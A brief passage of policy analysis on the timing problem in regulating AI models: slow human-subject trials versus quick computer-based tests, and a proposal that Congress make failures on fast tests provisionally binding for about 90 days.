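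The hardest problem is delay, because the evidence that best predicts real harm takes the longest to collect. The laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, nearly all of the 60 days that the most demanding bill in Congress allows, not counting the time needed to recruit volunteers and analyse the results. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. A regulator with a deadline will therefore rely on computer-based tests, whose link to real harm is the least certain. Congress could make a failure on a quick test binding for a limited period, perhaps 90 days, and extend the block only if a slower test confirmed the danger or the developer refused to take part in one.
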